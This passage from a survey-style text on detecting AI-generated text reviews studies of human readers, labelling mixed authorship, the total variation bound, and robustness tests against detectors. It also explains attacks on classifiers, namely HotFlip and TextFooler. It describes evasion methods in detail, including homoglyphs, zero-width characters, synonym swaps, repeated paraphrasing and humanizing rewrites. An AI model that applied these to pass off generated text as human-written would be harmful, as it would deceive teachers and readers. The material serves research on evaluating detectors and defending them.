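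The gap between the two studies can't be attributed to experience alone, because their participants, tasks and materials also differed. Loth and colleagues' participants were mostly educated Europeans, not chosen for their experience with language models, who used a slider to judge fragments from a set that was almost all machine-written. Russell and colleagues paid freelancers $2 an article to read whole articles, half of them machine-written, and justify their verdicts. Within Russell and colleagues' first batch, however, both groups did the same task on the same articles, so the difference in their results must come from the readers.

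The researchers noticed one annotator with a near-perfect score, recruited four more with similar backgrounds, and all four did well on the same batch, so luck in choosing the experts is not a good explanation for their accuracy either. But this evidence covers only five people reading professionally edited journalism from 2024 models, and the skill can fail abruptly. One expert, who took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, caught 93.3% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of those that o1-pro wrote to avoid the clues.

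### Why a vote cannot rescue guessing

Voting helped the five readers who were each right 70% of the time only because each did better than chance. If five readers guess at random and independently, the chance that at least three are right is (10 + 5 + 1)/32, or one half. The same holds for any odd number of readers.

Majority voting helps little when each reader is only slightly better than chance. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced annotators were right about 52% of the time. Five independent readers with that accuracy would reach 54% by voting, and reaching 95% would take roughly 1,700 readers. Voting lowers accuracy when readers are slightly below chance. If each is right 46.6% of the time, as in the poetry study, a majority of five is right only 44% of the time.

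Annotators' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. The inexperienced annotators tended to make the same ones, such as treating any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of machine writing. The experts' vote worked because each was usually right alone and they watched for different things. One noticed that models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, and another looked at how natural the quotations sounded. By voting, the experts still caught all 30 articles that completely fooled their colleague.

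Keeping the reader-based rule but asking only good readers would require a way to identify them, and Russell and colleagues could do so only because they already knew who had written each article.

### Recording who wrote the text

A provenance label records how a text was produced, for example by a person or a language model, regardless of what readers think of it. A researcher who prompts a model and saves the output knows that a model wrote it, even if no reader could tell.

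Labels for human-written text are less certain. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that some of their magazine articles may contain AI edits. One precaution is to use older text. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, uses human texts from three collections from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT.

The label "machine-generated" records how a text was produced, so an edit can change the text's meaning without changing its label. Changing "moving" to "boring" in a film review reverses its sentiment, but if a model wrote the review, it is still a generated review. Preserving meaning matters only for whether the edited text is still useful to the attacker. A student who disguises a generated essay needs it to answer the question, while somebody filling web pages with spam may not care. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports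 that raters gave 70.4% of repeatedly paraphrased AI passages at least 4 out of 5 for preserving content. The other 30% are still machine-written, so the only question is how many are still useful, whereas in a sentiment task somebody would have to check whether their labels were still correct.

This removes the hardest step in defining an adversarial text, which was checking that the edit did not change the correct label. That check remains difficult when the edit is itself a piece of writing.

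### Mixed authorship

Suppose a person writes a paragraph and asks a language model to rewrite it, keeping the meaning and changing the wording where possible. Because the ideas come from the person and the sentences come from the model, even a complete log of the process doesn't determine whether the label should be "human" or "machine". Researchers have to choose a label, and they have not all chosen the same one.

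Perrone and Romano distinguish between who supplied a text's content and who supplied its wording. Each of their 1,800 human texts has three counterparts from each of four models, which are a text the model wrote on the same topic, the model's rewrite of the human text, and the model's rewrite of its own text. The rewritten human text has human content and model wording. When they score detectors, they put it in the positive class, so labelling it human counts as missing an AI text, even though that label would be correct for someone who wanted to know whose ideas they were reading.

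*PADBen* (Zha, Min and Shanu, 2025), another benchmark, uses five types of text and sets detectors five tasks. In each task, the more human or less processed type gets the label 0 and the other gets 1. Models' paraphrases of human text get a 1 in the first task, which compares them with people's paraphrases of human text. They get a 0 in the third task, which compares them with models' paraphrases of model text. A detector could do well on both tasks by ranking the three types in the right order, but no single cut-off between "human" and "machine" could fit both sets of labels.

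In *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) replace the two classes with four: human, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI. They label each text by the prompt that produced it, because they regard involvement as "ultimately a property of the authoring process". Sentence-by-sentence polishing counts as low involvement, and freer rewriting of the whole text counts as high. As a check, they measured each text's edit distance from its human original, scaled for length. With a suitable threshold, at least 90% of the low-involvement texts fell below it and at least 90% of the high-involvement texts fell above it.

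Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, label individual words instead. They align the model's version with the human original. An unchanged word gets 0, an inserted word gets 1, and a substituted word gets 1 minus its similarity to the word it replaced. The average of these scores is the text's overall degree of editing. If a model changes "moving" to "touching" in "A moving film from start to finish," and the two words have a similarity of 0.8, the new word scores 0.2 and the seven-word review scores 0.2/7, or about 0.03.

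Perrone and Romano also describe a proposal by Dycke and colleagues (2026) to set an explicit threshold for the share of AI-written tokens at which a document counts as AI-written. If a model wrote 40% of an essay's tokens, the essay counts as AI-written at a threshold of 30% and as human-written at 50%.

The rewritten paragraph would get these labels:

| Scheme | Label |
|---|---|
| Perrone and Romano | Human content with model wording; scored as AI |
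| Zha and colleagues, first task | 1, the model side |
| Zha and colleagues, third task | 0, the human side |
| Zhao and colleagues | High AI involvement, or low if the prompt allowed only light polishing |
| Bao and colleagues | A score from 0 to 1 for each word |
| Dycke and colleagues | AI if the model's share of the tokens reaches the threshold |

The reverse case, in which a person edits a model's text, gets less attention, and neither Perrone and Romano nor Zha and colleagues include a category for it. A token threshold can still be applied. If a model writes the seven-word review and a person replaces one word, the model's share is six sevenths. Bao and colleagues' detector gives lower scores to AI text after people have edited it, which seems sensible, but those scores are estimates, not recorded labels. Under a stricter rule, the text could count as machine-written however much the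 person changes, but that becomes hard to defend once the person has replaced every sentence.

Repeated paraphrasing by models raises the same problem, even though no person is involved. If a model wrote the first version and other models rewrote it, the label "machine" is correct at every stage, and Perrone and Romano's rewrites of model text keep their machine origin. Zha and colleagues also have a task that distinguishes one round of paraphrasing from three. Text paraphrased once is labelled 0 in that task, although it was labelled 1 in the third task and no person wrote any of it.

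When labels record degrees of AI involvement, the number of rewriting rounds should matter more. But Zhao and colleagues keep a text's original label after running it through a paraphrasing model once or twice to fool detectors, because they regard the paraphrase as an attack on an existing text and not a new act of writing. So a human draft that a model freely rewrites is labelled as having high AI involvement, while a draft that one model polishes and another then thoroughly rewords is still labelled as having low involvement. The two texts may contain equally little of the person's wording, and their labels differ because of the purpose of the last rewrite, which a detector can't observe.

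### One string from two sources

Suppose a person writes "A touching film from start to finish", and a model separately asked for a one-line review produces the same seven words. The two texts have different provenance labels, even though both labels are correct and certain.

A detector that uses only the text cannot always identify who wrote it, because a person and a model can produce the same string. A deterministic detector gives both copies the same label, so one label is wrong. Adding randomness doesn't help. If the detector labels the string "machine" with probability p, it is right about the model's copy with probability p and about the person's copy with probability 1 − p, which averages one half for any p.

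Scores for the degree of editing have the same problem. Bao and colleagues' rules give the sentence a score of 0 if a person wrote it, about 0.03 if a model changed one word of a person's review, and 1 if a model wrote all of it.

Independent coincidences like this become very rare as texts get longer, but copying can produce identical texts of any length. A model told to repeat a person's essay word for word outputs the same string, and the essay is still the person's work.

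Information from outside the text can distinguish the two copies. Loth and colleagues recommend cryptographic records that attach a history to content when it is created. The notation O(x) is also inadequate here, because it makes the true label depend on the text alone. A provenance label depends on the history of each copy, so two copies of the same text can need different values of O(x).

### The total variation bound

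Detectors don't have to be perfect to be useful, so it matters how often people and models produce the same texts. Sadasivan and colleagues used this overlap to derive a limit on how well any detector can perform.

Let H(s) be the probability that the human source produces the text s, and M(s) the probability that the model does. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = ½ Σ |M(s) − H(s)|,

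where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that M and H give to any set of texts, and the bound follows from this second description.

A detector gives each text a score and flags it as AI if the score reaches a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine texts that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags. The flagged texts form a set, to which M gives the probability TPR and H gives the probability FPR. These can't differ by more than TV, so

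TPR ≤ min(FPR + TV, 1).

Lowering the threshold from its highest value to its lowest moves both rates from 0 to 1 and traces out a curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To find the largest possible area, write t for TV and x for the false positive rate. The ceiling rises as x + t until x reaches 1 − t, then stays at 1:

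∫₀^(1−t) (x + t) dx + t = (1 − t)²/2 + t(1 − t) + t = ½ + t − t²/2.

Therefore AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2. At TV = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, so even the best detector would barely beat guessing. Detectors need a larger TV where false accusations do serious harm. For example, catching 90% of AI-written essays while accusing only 1% of honest students requires a TV of at least 0.89.

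The formula gives an upper bound on AUROC, which even the best detector does not always reach. The bound is reached if 10% of model output consists of texts that people never write, 10% of human output consists of texts that models never write, and the rest is identically distributed. If there are instead only two possible texts, and the first makes up 55% of model output and 45% of human output, TV is still 0.1 but the best AUROC is 0.55, which is below the bound.

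The bound holds for any two distributions, so whether it rules out reliable detection in practice depends on the actual total variation distance (TV), which nobody can compute for long texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models come closer to human writing, and support this with two small experiments. In one, larger networks more closely matched an artificial language of three-token sequences. In the other, the estimated distance between web text and GPT-2 output fell as the model grew, but the researchers had merged the whole vocabulary into five groups of tokens. Merging can only hide differences, so the true distances could be much larger than the estimates.

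A more capable model also need not write more like a person. Any detector's results give an estimate of the smallest value that TV could have, because TPR − FPR can't exceed it. Russell and colleagues' expert vote had a true positive rate of 99.3% and no false positives, which puts TV for those articles at about 0.99, and above 0.9 even after allowing for sampling error. The inexperienced readers' rates on the first batch would suggest only about 0.05. So readers can be at chance when the two distributions hardly overlap. (A watermark, a statistical pattern that a developer hides in a model's word choices, increases the distance on purpose.)

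### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but dispute the pessimistic conclusion drawn from it. The bound applies to a single text drawn from each distribution, but somebody investigating a suspected bot on social media can collect hundreds of posts. If n texts come independently from the same source and TV for a single text is above zero, TV between the two distributions of n-text collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) also calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of the texts.

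By Chakraborty and colleagues' analysis, the number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the distance requires about four times as many. The exact speed depends on how the distributions differ. The two examples above both have TV = 0.1 for a single text, but the best possible AUROC rises at very different rates:

| Texts from the source | Two texts, picked 55% and 45% of the time | 10% of texts unique to each source |
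|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.92 | almost 1 |

A longer text can replace several short ones, though less efficiently, because sentences in one document depend on each other. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to this case and find that the number of sentences required grows with the strength of the dependence. In their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. They also estimate that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.97 when six-word sequences are compared instead of single words. Part of that rise may be an artefact. Most six-word sequences occur only once in a sample of 500 passages from each source, so even two samples from the same author would appear to have little in common.

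The reply works for a bot but less well for a student who hands in one essay. A verdict based on 100 posts also labels the account rather than each post, and it assumes that one source wrote them all. If the owner writes half the posts and a model writes the rest, the problem of mixed authorship returns for the account, and the verdict does not show who wrote any given post.

### Repeated paraphrasing

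Chakraborty and colleagues also hold the two distributions fixed while the investigator collects more text, but an attacker can try to move the model's distribution. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, repeated paraphrasing moves it all the way to the human one.

The content of the text is fixed, and each sentence has a finite list of allowed phrasings. Each step picks a sentence at random and draws a new phrasing for it, favouring versions to which a scoring model gives a high probability. An acceptance rule may then reject the change. A parameter β controls how strongly the process favours high-probability versions. As long as a series of accepted changes can turn any version of the text into any other, the process gradually converges to a distribution that depends on β but not on the starting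 version.

In the simplest case, each of a text's n sentences is scored independently of the others, and each attempted change is accepted with probability τ. After k attempts, the distance from the final distribution is at most n·e^(−τk/n). For 20 sentences with every change accepted, 120 attempts bring the distance below 0.05. If half the changes are rejected, the same bound takes 240 attempts.

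The claim that rewriting can reach human writing depends mainly on a further assumption, that one value of β makes the final distribution match human writing exactly on every topic. The attacker can then estimate β from m examples of human writing, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. With enough examples and enough rewriting, TV goes to zero and the Sadasivan bound falls to 0.5. If paraphrases inherit the provenance label, the text is still labelled "machine", but nobody can tell that from the text any more.

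Collecting more texts doesn't necessarily defeat this attacker. The distance between two collections of 100 independent texts is at most 100 times the distance for one text, so the attacker can keep it below 0.1 by getting each text within 0.001 of the human distribution. In the 20-sentence example, that raises the attempts per text only from about 110 to about 200. The attacker must also estimate β a hundred times more precisely, which is harder because it takes 10,000 times as many human examples.

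The result is theoretical, and Ponde and colleagues report no experiments. Their process can't merge, split or reorder sentences, and every combination of allowed phrasings must make an acceptable text. The assumption about β also takes for granted that the process can reach the distribution of human writing, which is much of what one would want proved. Their second theorem drops this assumption, but the attacker then needs human examples with the same content as the target text. The theorem guarantees nothing until these examples outnumber the allowed versions of the text. A text of 20 sentences with five phrasings each has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion.

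## Testing generated-text detectors on human and machine writing

The total variation bound applies to the best possible detector. Actual detectors can do much worse, and how much worse depends partly on how a text was edited after its first draft. People run grammar checkers, change the formatting and hire editors, usually without trying to evade detection. Yet most robustness tests edit only the machine-written texts.

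### From a score to an accusation

One of the oldest detector scores is the mean log-likelihood. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Machine-generated texts usually score higher than human ones because language models tend to produce words that other language models also rate as likely. If the model gives "moving" a probability of 0.02 in the running film review and a rarer synonym 0.002, swapping in the synonym lowers the natural logarithm of that word's probability from −3.9 to −6.2. If the other six words keep their probabilities, the average falls by 0.33, which makes the review's score slightly more typical of human writing.

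Newer detectors use such probabilities differently. Fast-DetectGPT estimates how far a text's likelihood would drop if a few words changed, and Binoculars compares two language models' predictions for the text. Others, such as RADAR and several detectors based on RoBERTa, are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts.

The number of human texts a detector wrongly flags depends heavily on its threshold, τ. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports that a RoBERTa detector flagged 76.3% of formal human texts at its default threshold of 0.5. At 0.9999 it flagged none of them, but it caught only 1.2% of machine texts.

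A more careful method sets the threshold from human writing. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) split their unedited human documents in half, set τ at the 99th percentile of one half's scores, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, and checked the result on the other half. On texts from RAID, a large benchmark for detectors, Binoculars wrongly flagged 6 of the 720 held-out human documents (0.8%) and caught 531 of 720 machine documents, a true positive rate of 74%.

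That figure describes one strict threshold, whereas AUROC, the chance that a random machine text outscores a random human one, covers every threshold. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 human texts score 1 through 100 and τ is 99, so the detector wrongly flags one of them. Of four machine texts, two score 150 and two score 50.5, so the true positive rate is 50%. The first two outscore all 100 human texts and the other two outscore 50 each, so the machine text scores higher in 300 of the 400 possible pairs and AUROC is 0.75. If an edit moves all four machine texts to 90.5, each outscores 90 human texts and AUROC rises to 0.90, but the true positive rate falls to zero.

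### Editing both classes

The usual robustness test compares edited machine text with unedited human text. Shill and Nandi added a second comparison, in which both classes receive the same edit. Let S be the detector's score, H and M the unedited human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the same texts after edit a. The one-sided and two-sided measures are

AUROC₁(a) = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

AUROC₂(a) = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ)).

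The study ran nine detectors on 1,440 human and 720 machine documents from RAID, with 11 kinds of edit, from misspellings to paraphrase. It then repeated the test on equally large samples from another benchmark, DetectRL, with seven kinds of edit. The thresholds were set on the unedited human texts and stayed fixed.

One of the edits inserts zero-width characters, which are stored in the text but take up no space on screen. On unedited RAID texts, the log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.752. Inserting the characters only into machine texts raised this to 0.996, making the detector appear almost perfect. When the characters were in both human and machine texts, the AUROC was 0.576, not far above guessing. At the threshold meant to flag 1% of human documents, the detector flagged 98% of edited human documents.

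The detector had mostly been responding to the invisible characters. Shill and Nandi measured how far inserting them moved each class's scores, in units of the original gap between the average human and machine scores. Human texts moved 2.3 units towards "machine" and machine texts only 1.4. A likely reason is that the insertions were dense enough to break up every three-character sequence, and a language model quickly learns to predict a recurring symbol.

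Other detectors reacted differently to the same edit on RAID:

| Detector | AUROC, unedited | AUROC, machine text edited | AUROC, both edited | Edited machine texts flagged | Edited human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 6% | 2% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
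| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |

As in the worked example, RADAR's one-sided AUROC improved even though the detector stopped catching anything. A detector that performs better on unedited text is not necessarily safer on edited text. When Shill and Nandi replaced the language model inside Fast-DetectGPT with the larger pair that its developers recommend, AUROC on unedited text rose from 0.828 to 0.854, but the share of edited human documents flagged rose from 2% to 99.9%.

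Across both benchmarks, editing only the machine text raised AUROC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and edit, 31 of them significantly. Editing both the human and machine text significantly raised AUROC in none of the combinations and significantly lowered it in 93.

Total variation distance helps to explain this. Applying the same edit rule to every text, regardless of who wrote it, cannot increase the distance between human and machine texts, so it cannot help the best possible detector. Editing only one class can create a difference that wasn't there before. For example, if a test inserts invisible characters only into machine texts, a detector can identify those texts by the characters alone.

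The definition of an adversarial text also covers both human and machine writing. If a detector correctly classifies a document as human-written but flags it after an edit that doesn't change its provenance label, the edited document meets all three conditions, even though its writer wanted it to pass as human.

However, the 98% doesn't predict how many people a detector would wrongly flag in practice, because few honest writers submit text full of invisible characters. If 2% of human documents contained them, the log-likelihood detector's overall false positive rate would be 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 98%, or about 2.9%. The two-sided AUROC can also understate how well an evasion attempt works. Swapping in synonyms lowered Binoculars' AUROC from 0.85 to 0.67 when only machine texts had the swaps, but only to 0.80 when both classes did. The 0.67 is the better guide to evasion, because a detector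 would have to distinguish the edited machine text from ordinary human writing. Shill and Nandi therefore recommend reporting both how much edited machine text a detector catches and how much edited human text it flags.

Provenance labels can become wrong if files are mixed up later. Shill and Nandi also found wrong labels in DetectRL. In one of the benchmark's prepared evaluation sets, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled "human" contained machine text, as did about a third of the "human" records in the matching training set. Shill and Nandi went back to the source files, where the labels were correct.

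### What cleaning can undo

Invisible characters and homoglyphs (letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, such as the Cyrillic "о") are easy to remove before scoring. Shill and Nandi deleted zero-width characters, used a table of 47 pairs to replace look-alikes with the letters they resemble, and then applied NFKC, a standard conversion that turns variant forms of a character into a plain one.

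Cleaning exactly restored 97% of the documents with zero-width characters, and detection returned to its original level for all nine detectors. The log-likelihood detector's false positive rate fell from 98.5% back to 1.0%. For homoglyphs, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original level, but only 31% of the documents were restored exactly, mainly because the table lacked one of two look-alikes for the capital I. When an edit had added repeated spaces, collapsing them brought detection back to 90–100%, though one detector then wrongly flagged slightly more unedited human texts.

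All three steps are necessary because NFKC does not convert Cyrillic letters into Latin ones. In Creanga and Dinu's experiment, homoglyphs caused the RoBERTa detector to miss 41% of machine texts. It still missed 41% with NFKC alone, but only 2% when a table of look-alike characters was added.

A larger table can reverse more substitutions but also alter more unedited text. Unicode publishes a list with 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters. On the DetectRL texts, it reversed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the table of 47. On RAID, whose homoglyphs the small table was designed for, the long list gained little, reversing 99.9% against 99.3%. It also altered 15.3% of unedited RAID documents, against 2.8% for the small table, and four of the nine detectors flagged more unedited human texts as a result. The list often maps several characters to the same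 letter, so a look-alike of capital I can become a lower-case l, which leaves the detector with a misspelling instead of a homoglyph.

A cleaner cannot reverse synonym substitution the way it reverses character swaps. A Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word is almost certainly out of place, and the table gives its replacement. But if a review reads "A touching film from start to finish", the cleaner cannot tell from the text whether the writer first wrote "moving". Changing every "touching" to "moving" would also alter the reviews of people who chose "touching" themselves.

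In Shill and Nandi's RAID sample, the swaps affected about a fifth of the words. Cleaning restored none of the documents. Their average similarity to the originals, measured by shared three-character sequences, was 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 after. Binoculars' true positive rate fell from 74% to 30%. The trained classifiers' rates fell much less (RADAR's fell from 24% to 16%), but they had detected little to begin with. The swaps caused hardly any false positives because they also lowered the scores of human texts.

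### Does paraphrasing hide machine text?

Some recent studies report that paraphrasing hides machine writing less well than synonym swaps do, even though a paraphrase replaces far more of the text. When Shill and Nandi applied DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023, to the RAID texts, AUROC rose for five of the nine detectors, but all nine detected fewer machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. They attribute this to DIPPER leaving its own traces and making the scores of machine texts more uniform. As in the worked example, more of the texts can then score above a typical human text even though fewer reach the threshold.

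The effect of rewriting on detection also depends on the rewriter. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) had DIPPER and GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same machine-written Reddit comments. DIPPER made the comments easier for both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars to detect, while GPT-4o-mini made them harder to detect. *Triospect*, by Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026), tests a mixture of rewrites intended to make AI text look human, using a new collection called Humanize-16K. These rewrites harmed detection far more.

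The following results keep the detector the same, except in the second row:

| Texts | Detector | Rewriter | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | Binoculars | DIPPER | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| RAID | Lastde | DIPPER | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| RAID | Binoculars | DIPPER | Caught at 1% false positives | 74% | 68% |
| DetectRL | Binoculars | DIPPER | Caught at 1% false positives | 73% | 78% |
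| Reddit comments | Binoculars | DIPPER | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Reddit comments | Binoculars | GPT-4o-mini | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Humanize-16K | Binoculars | Humanizing rewrites | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Humanize-16K | Binoculars | Humanizing rewrites | Caught at 1% false positives | 83% | 30% |

So changing any one of the detector, the measure, the rewriter or the collection of texts can reverse the conclusion. The source of the original text has a large effect even without rewriting. In Shill and Nandi's study, Binoculars perfectly separated human writing from some ChatGPT output, but its AUROC was only 0.43 for text from the older model MPT with random sampling.

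The amount of rewriting also affects detection. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) had a small language model rewrite ChatGPT answers lightly and then heavily, and scored them with five trained classifiers on two datasets. Light rewriting raised AUROC in nine of the ten cases. The paper says this happened "without exception", but one classifier's AUROC fell from 0.990 to 0.951. Heavy rewriting left AUROC below its original level in eight of the ten cases.

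Creanga and Dinu also conclude that rewriting made machine text easier to detect, but in their own figures the share of texts detected fell from 100% to 95% after three rounds of rewriting. The detector also flagged 76% of formal human texts at the same threshold, so even 95% is unimpressive.

Paraphrasing may help a detector if it leaves traces, but rewriting aimed at detectors still defeats many of them. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on academic abstracts that a model had written or revised. The detectors flagged between 56% and 87% of the abstracts, depending on the detector and the period, but at most 4% after an evasion tool had rewritten them. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense, so some may have been useless to someone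 trying to cheat. Human editing was less effective than such tools in the *Triospect* experiments, where an ordinary detector still did well on machine texts that paid editors had heavily revised.

Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing as a defence. They rewrote every incoming document and scored the rewrite, which an attacker cannot control. With Fast-DetectGPT, this lowered AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on unedited texts, because the rewriting removed most of the difference between human and machine texts.

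### False accusations without an attack

The best commercial detectors make few mistakes on unedited human prose. In Karr and colleagues' study, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 306 abstracts from 2013–15, before AI writing tools existed. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors from either detector on 200 human texts from RAID. For similar texts, these results make a false-positive rate above about 1% (abstracts) or 1.5% (RAID) unlikely, though they cannot show that the rate is zero.

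Those results depend on which verdicts count as detecting AI use, because both detectors can also return "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few human essays labelled "AI", but many more false positives when "mixed" also counted as AI use. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting low-confidence ones raised the false-positive rate about tenfold.

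Text length also affects detector performance. In Shill and Nandi's study, RADAR's true positive rate rose from 24% to 74% on 50-word extracts, but it also flagged 61% of human extracts. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate stayed at 1% on texts of that length, but its true positive rate fell from 72% to 32%.

Human editing can make a detector more or less likely to mistake human writing for machine text. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers before and after professional editing. The editing company allowed its staff to use AI only for catching mechanical errors, so the edited manuscripts were still human writing. On the manuscripts from 2018–22, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Another table in the paper gives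 somewhat different changes for the same period, so the direction of each change is more certain than its size.

Across 13 detectors, false positive rates on the unedited manuscripts ranged from 0% to 100%. The extremes reflect the thresholds as much as the detectors, because Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores to run from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cutoff for all of them. They also had no edited machine texts for comparison, whereas such tests usually edit only the machine texts. Their test can therefore show that editing changes which writers are falsely flagged, but not whether it makes human and machine writing harder to tell apart.

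### When the rewriter is a model

A two-sided test counts every flagged human text as an error, which is right only if the text still counts as human-written after the edit. Adding invisible characters or having a person copy-edit the text clearly doesn't change its label, but paraphrasing it with a language model may, because the model then supplies the wording.

Park and Kim (2026), in *Relational Over-Regularization*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 paraphrase both human and machine texts. Their detector flagged 88% of the paraphrased human texts as machine-written, compared with 1.6% of human texts in an ordinary test. An earlier detector, CoCo, flagged 85% of the paraphrased human texts. Park and Kim's detector was still 91% accurate, but only because about nine in ten of the test texts were machine-written, as its error rates imply. Park and Kim attribute the flags to the paraphrasing, which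 gave the human texts a model's patterns, and not to a failure of the detectors.

Whether that defence succeeds depends on how the texts are labelled. If the label is based on who wrote the original, the detector misclassified 88% of the human texts. If it is based on the wording, those flags were correct, and the test contained almost no human writing that the detector could have wrongly flagged.

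The meaning of Karr and colleagues' results can change in the same way. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of published abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% of the revised abstracts from 2013–15. For a university that permits help with wording but forbids generated arguments, those flags are false positives, and a detector that recognised the model's wording perfectly would produce more of them.

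## Attacks, and defences that come without a proof

Most of the edits in Shill and Nandi's tests followed a fixed rule and ignored the detector's score. A determined attacker uses the score to choose the next edit. TextAttack, an open-source library of such attacks, builds each one from four parts:

- a goal, usually any wrong prediction, which ends the search
- a transformation, which proposes edits, such as replacing a word with one of its 50 nearest neighbours
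- constraints, which reject some proposals, for example because the edited sentence differs too much from the original
- a search method, which sets the order in which to try edits and decides which ones to keep

The transformation and constraints determine the perturbation set, and the search method determines how much of it the attack explores.

Attackers also differ in their access to the classifier. White-box attackers have its weights and can compute gradients. Black-box attackers can only submit texts and read the outputs, which may include a probability for each label.

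### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a character-level classifier that sorts news items by topic. The attack is white-box, and its main technique is to estimate the effect of every possible character substitution at once.

The review "A moving film from start to finish." has 35 characters, counting spaces and the full stop. With an alphabet of 70 symbols, there are 35 × 69 = 2,415 ways to substitute one character, and testing them all would take 2,415 runs of the classifier. HotFlip needs one forward pass to get the prediction and one backward pass to get the gradient.

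The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place for that character and 0 everywhere else. Let J be the loss, which rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The gradient contains a number for every symbol at every position, which is the rate at which J would rise if that entry grew. Replacing character a with character b moves a's entry from 1 to 0 and b's entry from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

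∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a).

Suppose the gradient of the loss at the third letter of "moving" is −0.3 for "v" and 0.5 for "r". Changing "v" to "r" should raise the loss by about 0.8. This is only an estimate, because a gradient describes the effect of changes much smaller than a letter flip. HotFlip picks the flip with the highest estimate.

To make several flips, the attack uses beam search. At each step it keeps the best few partly edited texts, recomputes their gradients and extends each of them. Three flips with a beam of ten take about 30 forward and 30 backward passes, while testing every option would take more than 70,000 passes. The attack treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips, because it shifts each later character in the word by one place.

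Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attack change up to 10% of an article's characters, and only where the result was not a known word. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when the wrong answer had to have a confidence of 0.9. Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic of an article about Soweto's centenary from World to Science/Technology. The changes lowered human readers' median accuracy only from 87.49% to 85.71%. A character-level network computes a vector for any string, and a small change to the string can move that vector a long way. When "local" was changed to "loral", the nearest words included "moral" and "coral" but not "local".

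The same method was much less effective against a sentiment classifier that takes whole words as input. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. With one or two swaps, they found successful attacks for only 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had got right.

### TextFooler on the film review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that doesn't need gradients because it was designed for attackers who can see only a classifier's predictions and their probabilities.

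It starts by ranking the words. Suppose the classifier gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records the drop. If a deletion changes the prediction, it also adds the rise in the probability of the new label. Invented but plausible numbers might look like this:

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
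| finish | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| film | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| start | 0.86 | 0.04 |

TextFooler leaves out common function words such as "a", "from" and "to", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

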